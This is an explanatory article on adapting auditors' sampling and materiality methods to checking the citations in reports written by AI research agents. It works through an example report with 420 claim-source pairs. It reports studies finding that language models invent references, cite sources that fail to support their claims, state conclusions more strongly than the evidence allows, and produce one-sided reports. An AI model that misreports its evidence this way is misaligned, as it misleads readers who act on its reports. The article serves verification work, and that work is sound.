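# Audit sampling for checking the evidence in AI outputs

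## What audit sampling is and why AI-written evidence calls for it

Audit sampling is a way of checking a large set of records by examining only some of them. A big company may book millions of transactions a year, and its auditors cannot trace every one to an invoice or a bank statement. Instead, they check a limited number closely and draw a conclusion about the whole set. Reports written by language models raise a similar problem. A long report may contain hundreds of cited statements, and someone relying on it will have time to open only a few dozen of the sources.

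*AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors of US listed companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account or group of similar transactions to judge some feature of the whole. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives the example of an auditor who tests several inventory items. The auditor is sampling if they mean to project the result to the entire inventory, but not if they only want to find out whether those few items are wrong. Similarly, a reader who checks three suspicious footnotes learns only about those three. The population is the set of items the checker wants to draw a conclusion about, and a sample has to represent it.

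Auditors sample statistically or nonstatistically. A statistical sample is selected at random and evaluated using probability to measure the risk of being misled. Any other sample is nonstatistical, even one selected at random, if the auditor judges the results without such a calculation. The PCAOB accepts both and treats the choice as a matter of cost and effectiveness. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large accounting firms and found them evenly divided between the two methods for testing a client's controls, that is, whether the company follows its own procedures for approvals and the like. Much of the extra cost of statistical sampling comes from training people and selecting items from badly organised records. Selecting items from an AI-written report takes little work, since software can list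 the citations and draw from the list in seconds.

Auditors used sampling well before they used statistics. According to the AICPA guide, many audits covered every transaction until around 1900, when American companies grew too large for this. For decades afterwards, auditors tested as many items as seemed right to them; a programme of procedures printed in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* in 1917 included selecting "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the institute asked how much sampling a single audit needed, published several accountants' answers and found no clear-cut pattern in them. By then some auditors were trying statistical methods, though some colleagues had doubts. An institute committee ruled in 1962 that the profession's standards permitted these methods, and in 1981 the institute issued a general standard for statistical and nonstatistical sampling. AS 2315 repeats that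 standard's definition of sampling word for word. The variation in the 1955 answers is still a good practical argument for a statistical plan, because two people who agree on how much error they can tolerate, how much they expect and what risk they will accept should arrive at about the same sample size.

### What can go wrong

A sample always leaves some uncertainty, and the PCAOB justifies accepting it by comparing the cost of examining everything with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the potential harm outweighs the cost, the auditor has to examine everything.

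Sampling risk is the uncertainty that comes from checking only some of the items. The sample may contain proportionately more or fewer errors than the population, so the auditor may reach a different conclusion from the one that the same check on every item would have produced. Larger samples reduce this risk but not nonsampling risk, which covers every other way the auditor can go wrong, such as choosing an unsuitable procedure or failing to recognise an error in a document. In the standard's example, an auditor writes to customers to confirm the debts on the books. These letters cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded, however many the auditor sends. Similarly, someone who confirms that each cited web page exists, without reading whether it supports the sentence, could check every citation in a report and miss most of what is wrong with it. No sampling method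 measures nonsampling risk, according to the AICPA guide, and auditors have to reduce it through planning and supervision.

Sampling risk can lead to two wrong decisions. Incorrect acceptance means that the sample supports the conclusion that the accounts are free of material misstatement (error large enough to matter to their users) when they are not. Incorrect rejection means that the sample supports the conclusion that the accounts are materially misstated when they are not. Auditors worry more about incorrect acceptance because it gives nobody a reason to look again. An incorrect rejection leads them to do extra work, which wastes effort but ordinarily corrects the mistake.

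In an example in AS 2315, an auditor tests whether staff followed a prescribed procedure and will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5 percent. If 60 items show no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low; if they show two or more, the risk is too high. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent in a large population, a random sample of 60 would show no failures with probability 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. That is the risk of incorrect acceptance for an auditor who accepts only when the sample has no failures. Incorrect rejection is far more likely. If the true rate is 2 percent, which is well within the limit, a sample of 60 will still show two or more failures about a third of the time.

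### Citations that do not hold

The crudest citation error is a source that does not exist, and researchers can count such errors at scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly parsed titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those. Because references can also go unmatched for reasons other than fabrication, the team measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its stable level before the spread of language models and attributed the excess to the models.

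By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 across the four collections, though they were not individually identified. Zhao and colleagues think the estimate is probably too low, because their matching forgives misspellings and tests only whether the title is real. A later analysis counted affected papers instead of references and also found an increase. Retraction Watch (2026), in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, described a letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

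In the larger audit, most of the growth came from papers in which under a tenth of the references were unmatched. Papers with many invented sources remained rare. Casual checking can easily miss fakes spread this thinly. If one of a paper's fifty references is invented, a reader who looks up five has a one in ten chance of finding it.

Professional readers let such references through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and found that 85.3 percent of those they traced from bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version. Looking up a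 title takes about a minute, and the most likely explanation for the missed citations is that reviewers seldom do it.

A source can also exist and fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues call this the more prevalent problem and the harder one to detect. In May 2026 a group at the accounting firm PwC published measurements of it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, set up 14 models as deep research agents, systems that search the web at length and write a cited report, and gave them questions from two public benchmarks. A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with the citations that applied to it, and fetched the cited pages. Each pair then went through three yes-or-no checks:

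- Does the link open?
- Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
- Does the page support the specific facts in the claim?

A judge model, meaning a language model used to decide whether a source supports a claim, answered the second and third.

For the eleven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 percent of links worked and 81 to 96 percent of pages were relevant. But the judge found that the share of facts supported ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. (The three open-source models mostly failed to produce a cited report.) So these reports nearly always pass the checks a hurried reader is likely to make, which are clicking the link and glancing at the page. When Onweller and colleagues allowed longer searches by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and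 from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent.

These percentages are rough. The judge was a model, which the group calibrated by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand, and it was instructed to fail a claim when uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all. The instruction and the citation rule probably both lower the scores. The fourteen models are also no longer the newest.

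Later studies cover more recent systems but measure other things, so their figures do not extend the PwC series. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) extracted each report's main conclusions and had a model score how far they went beyond the cited evidence taken as a whole. On every system and every set of questions, at least 22 percent of conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence allowed. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 percent or more for Gemini Deep Research. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) asked 14 models clinical questions and required a verbatim quotation from a medical guideline for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported just 37.1 percent;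 the best models reached 72 to 78 percent. Much of this shortfall came from the choice of quotation. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the figure for Opus 5 rose to 85.1 percent, so the guidelines supported many claims that the model's own quotations did not fully support.

Researchers in this field already use sampling, for the same reason auditors do. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source multi-agent research systems. They could not check every sentence that every agent wrote, so they sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 questions. Depending on the system, the agents that assemble the final reports made mistakes in 17 to 93 percent of the sampled sentences. These mistakes included missing citations as well as unsupported statements. Such a sample shows how a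 system performs on average, but someone reading a single report has to decide whether to rely on that particular report.

### A report with 420 pairs

Suppose a research agent has written a long report for people who must act on it. Each check covers one claim-source pair, meaning one factual claim and one source cited for it, and the report contains 420 pairs. Checking them all at fifteen minutes each would take 105 hours, but the budget allows only 80 checks, or 20 hours.

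The checkers start with the 20 key pairs that support the report's main conclusions and check all of them. This follows the PCAOB rule that auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. They use their remaining 60 checks on a random sample of the other 400 pairs, leaving 340 unchecked.

Results for the 20 key pairs apply only to those pairs and carry no sampling risk, though a checker may still misread a source. The checkers use results for the 60 to estimate errors among the 400. If three of the 60 are wrong, the natural projection is 5 percent of 400, or about 20 wrong pairs, and the checkers add any errors they found among the key pairs. Pooling all 80 into one error rate would be a mistake, because the checkers chose the first 20 for their importance and those pairs don't represent the rest.

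The AICPA guide describes a similar case. A company has added $2 million of fixed assets, made up of five large additions worth $1.6 million and 400 small ones worth $400,000 in total. The auditor examines the five large additions in full and then has to decide what to do about the small ones. According to the guide, that decision depends on the risk of material misstatement in the small additions, not on the 80 percent of the money already covered. Likewise, 20 sound key pairs in the report support the conclusions that depend on them, but they don't show how the agent handled the other 400.

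### How far the comparison with accounts goes

Checking citations in AI-written text closely resembles auditing in some respects. Auditors mostly check figures that someone has already compiled, whereas opinion pollsters have to estimate something unknown. Someone checking citations likewise starts with finished text that makes definite claims. Accounts also tend to contain a few very large amounts and many small ones, and similarly, a report's argument usually depends on a few claims, while most of the others supply background.

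Audit methods that rely on value are harder to apply to AI-written evidence. An invoice has an amount printed on it, so an auditor can rank items by size and say what share of the money a test has covered. Because a claim has no recorded value, somebody has to decide which 20 pairs are key or assign each pair a weight, and two careful people may do it differently. The size of an error is also harder to measure. An invoice can be wrong by $300, but a source may support only half of a sentence, or support it with a qualification that the sentence drops.

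Checkers also have to decide where one claim ends and another begins. "Sales rose 12 percent in 2024, mainly because of exports" could be one claim or two, and if it cites two sources it could yield up to four claim-source pairs. The studies above used different rules. Onweller and colleagues let one citation cover a run of earlier sentences; Zhang and colleagues, in their main analysis, let it cover only the claim sentence just before it; Singha Roy and colleagues extracted only the conclusions, about six or seven per report. The same text could yield seven items or several hundred, with a different error rate each time. The figure of 420 in the example therefore depends on a counting rule, which the checkers have to set before they draw the sample.

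Auditors also have evidence besides the sample. They study the company's controls and compare this year's figures with last year's. This is partly why their samples can be small. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, most samples for checking the details of an account had between 10 and 100 items. One firm accepted 30 percent confidence from the sample when its other evidence was strong and the risks were low, but required 95 percent when that support was missing. Someone reading a report written by an AI system they cannot inspect is usually in the second situation, with little evidence beyond the sample.

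## Defining what is sampled and what counts as an error

Before choosing what to check, the checkers have to settle the list they will sample from, and they start by saving one final version of the output. They need a saved version because a language model given the same request twice will usually write two different reports, and a report in a shared document can change while people are checking it. They also record the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents, which will change if anyone edits the text. When they find an error, they log it but don't correct it until they have finished checking, because a correction would change the number of errors in the report.

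Checkers also need a fixed copy of the sources because, as Onweller and colleagues warn, cited web pages can disappear or change. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by taking documents from the research systems' logs, which hold the text the agents retrieved. Checkers without such logs can have software save a copy of every cited page on the day they freeze the text of the report.

Next they list and number all 420 claim-source pairs. They take out the 20 key pairs, renumber the rest, and only then use a random number generator to pick the 60. If they drew pairs before the list was complete, pairs added later would have no chance of selection, and the PCAOB standard requires that every item in the population have a chance. Someone who learned the chosen numbers early could also correct only those 60 pairs.

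Some sampling lists deliberately leave out part of the material. Hirsch and colleagues checked only running text, so their error rates don't cover numbers in tables. Anyone who makes a similar exclusion should state it next to the result.

### One sentence, four ways to count

Take again the sentence "Sales rose 12 percent in 2024, mainly because of exports", with two citations at the end, one to the company's annual report and one to a trade association's survey. Suppose the annual report gives the 12 percent but no reason for it. The survey says that exports grew across the industry and never mentions the company. The error rate for this sentence depends on what the checkers count:

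| Sampling unit | Items | Items in error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 (annual report, survey) | 0, since both exist | 0% |
| Sentence | 1 | 1, since part of it lacks support | 100% |
| Atomic claim | 2 (the rise, its cause) | 1 (the cause) | 50% |
| Claim-source pair | 4 (each claim with each source) | 3 (all but the rise with the annual report) | 75% |

All of these rates are correct, but they measure different things. Counting references is enough for finding invented sources. Sentences are easy to list, but a long sentence with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Atomic claims, which each assert a single fact, come closest to what a reader relies on, but checking one may require opening several sources. The example uses claim-source pairs because checking a pair always means comparing one claim with one source, which makes the work easy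 to plan.

Sampling claim-citation pairs has drawbacks too. A claim with three citations has three chances of being selected, which may give it more influence than it deserves unless the checkers also weight claims by importance. Some claims are also supported only by two sources together. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes an evaluation that judges a claim against each of its sources independently, so every source that supports only half of the claim fails.

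Judging citations together instead of one at a time can change the result a great deal. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) presents a research agent whose citations scored between 56 and 61 percent for accuracy, depending on the version, when a judge model judged each one alone. When the developers drew 20 cases at random and had all the citations for a claim judged together, accuracy was about 90 percent. The sample is small, and the developers were explaining a low score for their own system, but a gap of 30 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

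The checkers adopt two rules for the 420 pairs. First, if a citation's position shows which part of a sentence it belongs to, they list it only with that part. If the annual report's citation had come straight after "2024", the sentence would have produced two pairs and one error. Second, a source passes if it supports the whole claim, or if it supports part of the claim and the claim's other citations support the rest.

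### What claim-extraction software leaves out

Listing hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so people usually have a language model do it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a method from Microsoft Research called Claimify, which has four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each as context.
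2. A model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinion from the others.
3. The model looks for ambiguity. If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, the model discards all of it, including any part that was clear.
4. The model divides what remains into claims that make sense on their own, adding implied context in square brackets.

The third step makes sense for fact-checking but is awkward for sampling, because it removes vague sentences from the population and nobody checks them. The checkers should keep the discarded sentences and review them separately.

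Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify and three other claim extraction methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One method, VeriScore, produced 7,420 claims and another, DnD, produced 27,717. The researchers also broke sentences into small pieces of information and measured the share of verifiable pieces that the claims captured. VeriScore captured 56 percent, Claimify 88 percent and DnD 92 percent. However, 11 percent of DnD's claims did not follow from the original text, so a checker would waste time on statements that nobody had made. Claimify is the researchers' own method, and they ran all four on GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models may miss less, but the methods would still differ in how finely they split the text.

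Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one claim about each state. But someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Claims like the last one are nearly always true, so adding them lowers the error rate without making the report more reliable.

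Extracting a claim can also remove its context. In another of their examples, a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A checker who finds him opposing regulation of healthcare might then mark a correct sentence as false. Leaving claims merged causes the opposite mistake. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the verifying model tended to approve an unsplit statement when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

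Manual checks of more recent claim extraction suggest that such faults are uncommon. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for verifying answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments, mostly slight changes of meaning and incomplete splitting. Correcting them barely changed the scores. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors reviewed 410 extracted claims and found that one misstated the original text and 13 made no sense without their context. Both checks used question-answering text, and claims are probably harder to extract from a long report with cross-references and tables.

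The checkers can test their list of claims with little effort. They pick ten paragraphs of the report at random, write down the claims in each by hand, and look for them in the list. If several are missing, they rebuild the list before drawing the sample.

### The scoring sheet

Each sampled pair gets a row on a sheet with five separate questions:

| Attribute | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
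| Existence | Does the source exist, or did it once? | Search a catalogue such as Crossref, OpenAlex or WorldCat; look up dead links in a web archive |
| Details | Are the author, title, date and any quotation right? | Compare the reference with the source itself |
| Topic | Is the source about the subject of the claim? | Read the abstract or opening |
| Support | Does it support the claim as worded, including numbers and qualifications? | Find the passage, read around it, and copy it into the sheet |
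| Reliability | Is the source good enough to rest this claim on? | Apply tests chosen in advance, such as whether a journal has retracted the paper |

Most of the sheet follows the advice to students in *Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy*, by Tamas and Kamminga of Wageningen University. They describe a citation as a promise that the source exists, supports the claim, is valid, and is relevant where the author uses it. They also had students copy the supporting passage for each citation into a log, which lets a second person see what a verdict is based on.

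The checkers score each attribute in its own column because a misspelt author and an invented study would count as the same error under a single score. The same 60 checks can then give five error rates, one for each attribute. The checkers name in advance which columns will decide whether the report is accepted or rejected. In the example, a pair is in error if it fails on existence or support, and the checkers also report the results for the other columns.

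Whether a cited source exists can be hard to judge, because a dead link may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1 percent of links failed, but only 3.5 percent were classed as hallucinated. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is strong evidence of invention but not proof. The models are older, but the distinction between stale and hallucinated links applies to any report.

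Checking the support column takes the most reading. Tamas and Kamminga describe a commentary that heavily criticises the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of medical studies. By June 2025 it had about 14,500 citations, and thousands of articles had cited it to defend using the scale. These citations would pass the checks for existence, details and topic but fail on support. A source can also be accurate but not apply to the setting in the claim. In their example, Dutch research on how much water dairy cows need is a poor basis for a claim about herds in Kenya, where cows give much less milk.

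Fully judging reliability takes expertise and time that most checkers lack. Tamas and Kamminga suggest asking a few simple questions that matter for the claim, and reporting only what the answers can show. For example, a checker might ask whether a web page is the original source of a figure or only repeats it.

Some sources will not open. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an automated audit of AI search tools, could not read roughly 15 percent of the cited pages and left them out of the calculations that needed their text. At that rate, a sample of 60 would contain about nine unreadable sources. Auditors follow a stricter rule. Under AS 2315, they can leave unexamined items alone only if their conclusion would stay the same even if all those items were wrong. Otherwise they have to find the evidence another way, which for a cited source could mean using a library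 or an archived copy. Checkers should not replace an unreadable source with an easier one, because the sample would then favour sources that open.

### Partial support

Suppose that in the 60 sampled pairs the sources fully support 48 claims, partly support nine and do not support three. The error rate is 20 percent if partial support counts as an error and 5 percent if it does not. Published measures differ on this point. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark with two citation scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and partial support is enough. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and the support must be full.

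Counting partial support as half an error would give 12.5 percent here, but the simple calculation of sampling risk uses whole errors, so the checkers need a yes or no for each pair. In the example, they first record full, partial or no support. They then count partial support as an error if the unsupported part is a number, a cause, a comparison or a missing qualification that a reader might act on. If a claim says a treatment benefits adults in general but the source reports a benefit only in patients over 65, the pair counts as an error. If the source confirms a merger and its price but not the month, the pair passes, provided nothing in the report depends on the month.

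A passage can also seem to fully support a claim until the checker reads the next paragraph. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but fails because of its context, a missing condition, or omitted contrary evidence. The checkers score such evidence as no support.

The checkers have to write these definitions down before they open the first source. Someone who has seen nine borderline pairs, and knows that the report passes at 5 percent and fails at 20, will find it hard to choose a rule impartially. In *CompareDR*, a benchmark for comparing research reports, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fixed 1,099 scoring criteria before evaluation began and used file hashes to tie each result to that version. Practice also helps checkers agree. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three people decide which sentences contained factual claims, agreement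 rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The checkers can practise on another report by the same system to leave the sample untouched, though some disagreement will remain.

### Claims without a citation

A list of claim-source pairs contains no uncited claims, so a sample from it can't reveal errors in them. Deleting a report's weakest citations but keeping the sentences could also lower its measured error rate. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) therefore uses two measures, the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all claims that outside evidence can verify. If two thirds of a report's claims have citations and 90 percent of those hold up, but only half of the uncited claims do, the first measure is 90 percent and the second is about 77 percent.

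The checkers treat uncited claims as a second population, with its own list and sample. First they remove sentences that need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a judge model that does this by separating factual statements from transitions, summaries and steps of reasoning. Suppose the example report has 150 uncited sentences and 110 remain after this filter. For each sentence they draw, the checkers try to find a source that supports it. They start with the report's own references, because a source cited elsewhere in the report may cover the claim.

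The checkers should not assume that an uncited claim is false. Hirsch and colleagues found that roughly 31 percent of the errors in final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q were statements that the material given to the agent did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, including accurate summaries that no longer cited their source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were unsupported statements. The checkers report results for uncited claims separately because a missing citation needs a different fix from a misleading one.

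### Evidence the report left out

Every check so far starts from something in the report, so none can reveal an omission, just as confirmation letters cannot reveal unrecorded debts. Paragraph .17 of AS 2315 tells auditors to sample instead from a source that would include the missing items. If a company owed a supplier money in December and left the debt off the books, it will probably still pay the bill in January or February. So the auditor samples payments made after the year end and checks whether each one paid a debt already owed in December and, if so, whether that debt appears in the accounts. Similarly, auditors start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

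For an AI-written report, the equivalent is a list of relevant sources that someone compiles without using the report. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, does something similar under controlled conditions. A model extracts the important points from a fixed set of files and web pages, people verify those points, and a second model scores the report 1, 0.5 or 0 on how well it covers each one. A reader checking a real report has no fixed set of pages and has to build one.

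Suppose the report with 420 pairs recommends that schools buy an online tutoring programme because such programmes raise test scores. A colleague who has not seen its references searches two research databases, with search terms and dates written down beforehand, and finds 90 evaluations of similar programmes. The checkers number these and draw 30 at random. Nine of the 30 found no improvement. The report cites three of the nine, and the other six appear neither in its references nor in any review it cites. Projected to the full list, about 18 of the 90 evaluations found no improvement and were left out. The report could have left them out even if all 60 sampled pairs were accurate.

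The checkers then read the six. If they are small trials of abandoned products, the recommendation may still hold, but if they include the largest trials in the field, it probably does not. The 30 evaluations take five hours at ten minutes each, in addition to the time needed for the 80 checks.

A quicker test is whether a report presents both sides at all. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked AI research tools debate questions and called an answer one-sided if it had no statements in favour or none against. They found that 54.7 percent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8 percent from Microsoft Copilot's equivalent. But the evidence on some questions does point one way, and a single perfunctory objection is enough for an answer to count as balanced. The test can suggest where to look for omissions, but it cannot replace the independent list.

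If the colleague asks the same AI system for relevant studies, or uses the same search engine with the same wording, the colleague's list may lack the same studies as the report. Auditors avoid this problem when they check payments, because the bank records a payment even if the debt is missing from the list of debts.

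## Setting the amount of error that can be tolerated

Once the checkers have a fixed list and a definition of error, they have to decide how many errors they can accept. Auditors base this decision on the people who will use the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2105*, a standard on materiality, uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), has a similar test, under which misstatements are material if one could reasonably expect them, alone or together, to influence users' economic decisions.

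Auditors consider users as a group and assume these users know something about business and will read the accounts with reasonable care. People checking a report often have an easier job because they know who will read it and can ask those readers what would change their decision.

### From the whole accounts to one sample

Auditors need materiality as an amount of money to plan their tests. They often start with a percentage of a total. The IAASB's examples are 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation, though it allows higher or lower figures. A manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $10 million might therefore set materiality at $500,000.

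If auditors applied that figure to each account separately, two accounts that each overstated profit by $300,000 would both pass, even though the total error would be $600,000. Both boards therefore require a lower limit for testing individual accounts, which the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement and the IAASB calls performance materiality. The difference between the two limits leaves room for errors that the auditor never finds and for known errors that the company doesn't correct. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) uses the term "aggregation risk" for the danger that these errors add up to a material amount.

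The auditor ordinarily lowers the limit again when sampling only part of an account, because the rest of the account may contain errors too. In the example, the auditor might tolerate $350,000 of error in the money customers owe, but only $300,000 in the smaller debts left after removing the largest ones. The standards give no formula for these reductions. According to the IAASB, setting performance materiality is "not a simple mechanical calculation" and depends partly on the errors found in earlier audits.

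The checkers can set a limit for the report with 420 pairs in the same way. The report's readers are the head teachers who will decide whether to buy the tutoring programme. Suppose they say they would stop trusting the report as a guide to the research if more than about 30 of the 400 background pairs were wrong. The checkers set their limit at 20, or 5 percent. The margin of ten allows for misleading sources the checkers wrongly pass and for errors in the uncited sentences, which also affect the readers' trust.

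This limit is strict by the standards of current systems. In the PwC measurements, even the best model's citations failed to support about 23 percent of its facts. If the system that wrote this report has a similar error rate, the report will probably fail. That doesn't justify raising the limit, which depends on what readers need rather than what the system can do. If anything, a poor record is a reason to leave a wider margin for undetected errors.

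New information may also change the limit during the work. If the head teachers announce that they will use the report's background chapters to train staff, an error there matters more. Under AS 2105, an auditor who lowers the limit has to reconsider the planned tests and do more work where needed. The checkers should be more suspicious of a reason to raise the limit, especially one that occurs to them after they have found several errors.

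### Checking the key pairs in full

A limit of 20 wrong pairs makes sense only if no single wrong pair could do serious damage. Under paragraph .21 of the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as an item whose potential error could alone equal or exceed tolerable misstatement. If tolerable misstatement is $300,000, an error in a single $2 million debt could exceed it, so the auditor checks that debt separately and samples from the rest.

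With no amounts to go by, the checkers find the key pairs by working backwards from the conclusion. They write down the recommendation and list what has to be true for it to hold. Then they find where the report asserts each of these things and note the pairs that support it. For the tutoring report, the result might look like this:

| What the recommendation depends on | Key pairs |
|---|---|
| Online tutoring raises test scores | 7 |
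| The schools in the trials resemble these schools | 4 |
| The price per pupil is within the budget | 3 |
| Cheaper alternatives work less well | 4 |
| Data-protection law allows the programme | 2 |

For each pair, the checkers ask whether the recommendation would change if the source did not support the claim. The price per pupil is an easy case, because if the figure is wrong, the programme could be unaffordable. The seven pairs on test scores are harder to judge. If one of the seven trials did not show the claimed gain, the recommendation might not change, but if four did not, it probably would. The checkers keep all seven because misstatements can be material individually or in combination. A pair about the early history of online tutoring stays among the 400, even if it is prominent in the text.

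Two people should do this tracing separately and compare their lists, because an assumption that the report never states clearly is easy to overlook. If an important step has no citation, the checkers look for evidence for it themselves instead of checking it only if it falls in the sample of uncited sentences.

The tolerable error for the 20 key pairs is zero. If the price in the source is twice the price in the report, the report fails as it stands, even if the other 19 pairs and the whole sample are correct. Someone then has to correct the price and reconsider the recommendation.

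Tracing could also produce 50 key pairs instead of 20, leaving only 30 checks for the sample. The checkers would then have to do more checks or accept a weaker conclusion from the sample. Quietly dropping key pairs to stay within the limit would defeat the purpose of the list.

### Small errors that still matter

A percentage limit can also excuse errors that it shouldn't. In the late 1990s some American companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings, according to a press release from their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which starts with a company whose errors overstate net income by 4 percent. The managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent.

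The staff rejected this reasoning. They accepted 5 percent as a first step, but wrote that relying exclusively on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The auditor also has to consider what the error does. The bulletin lists circumstances that may make a small error material, several of which have close equivalents in a cited report:

| Effect of a small error in accounts | Equivalent in the tutoring report |
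|---|---|
| Turns a loss into income | The report cites a trial as showing a gain, but scores fell |
| Puts the company within the terms of a loan | A wrong price puts the programme within the schools' budget |
| Hides a change in a trend | A wrong date hides that the newer trials found smaller gains |
| Conceals an unlawful transaction | An invented source conceals that a claim has no evidence |

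The checkers therefore name in advance some errors that they will never tolerate, wherever in the report they occur. In the example, these are an invented source and a reversed finding, where the source reports the opposite of the claim. If the sample contains one such error, the checkers withhold acceptance and search more widely, even if the error rate is well below 5 percent. Auditors who discover fraud ordinarily have to consider its implications more broadly than those of a simple mistake, and similarly, an invented source is a reason to look up every reference in the report.

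Naming these errors doesn't make the sample more likely to include them. If just one of the 400 background pairs contains a reversed finding, a random sample of 60 has a 15 percent chance of including it, and someone must then read the source to detect the error. Auditors face the same difficulty, and the PCAOB concedes that it is ordinarily impractical to design procedures to detect errors that are material only because of their nature. Invented sources are a partial exception, since software can easily look up every reference and checkers can then investigate those it can't find.

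The SEC staff were particularly concerned about intentional errors. They argued that auditors should not assume that even small ones are immaterial, because managers who misstate earnings on purpose presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. They also thought that investors would object to a practice of misstating earnings by just less than the threshold. The bulletin does not treat ordinary slips in this way, and it does not require companies to correct every clerical error. (It represents the views of the SEC's staff and is not a rule of the Commission itself.)

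Intent is hard to establish for a language model, but the checkers can record whether each error favours the programme. Suppose six sampled pairs pass with minor faults, and all six faults favour it. If such faults were equally likely to count for or against the programme, all six would favour it less than 2 percent of the time. The report may well be slanted, even though each fault alone is too small to count. The checkers also shouldn't offset errors in opposite directions against each other. In the bulletin's example, a company materially overstates both its revenue and its expenses, so its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. Likewise, understating one trial's gains doesn't make up for overstating another's.

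### Documents that can bear no error

For some documents, the tolerable error rate should be zero. One example is a table of drug doses, because a nurse may give a dose straight from it. If the table has 40 doses, a 5 percent limit would allow two wrong ones. The same limit may be acceptable for a literature overview, which readers use to find their way around a field. They will probably open a study before relying on it, so if 5 percent of the citations are wrong, they lose some time and perhaps miss a few studies.

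The checkers have to check all 40 doses, because the users need every entry to be right and a sample can show only that errors are probably rare. If one dose is wrong, even someone who checks 30 of the 40 has a one in four chance of missing it. Preferably, two people should do the check separately, in case one of them misreads a source.

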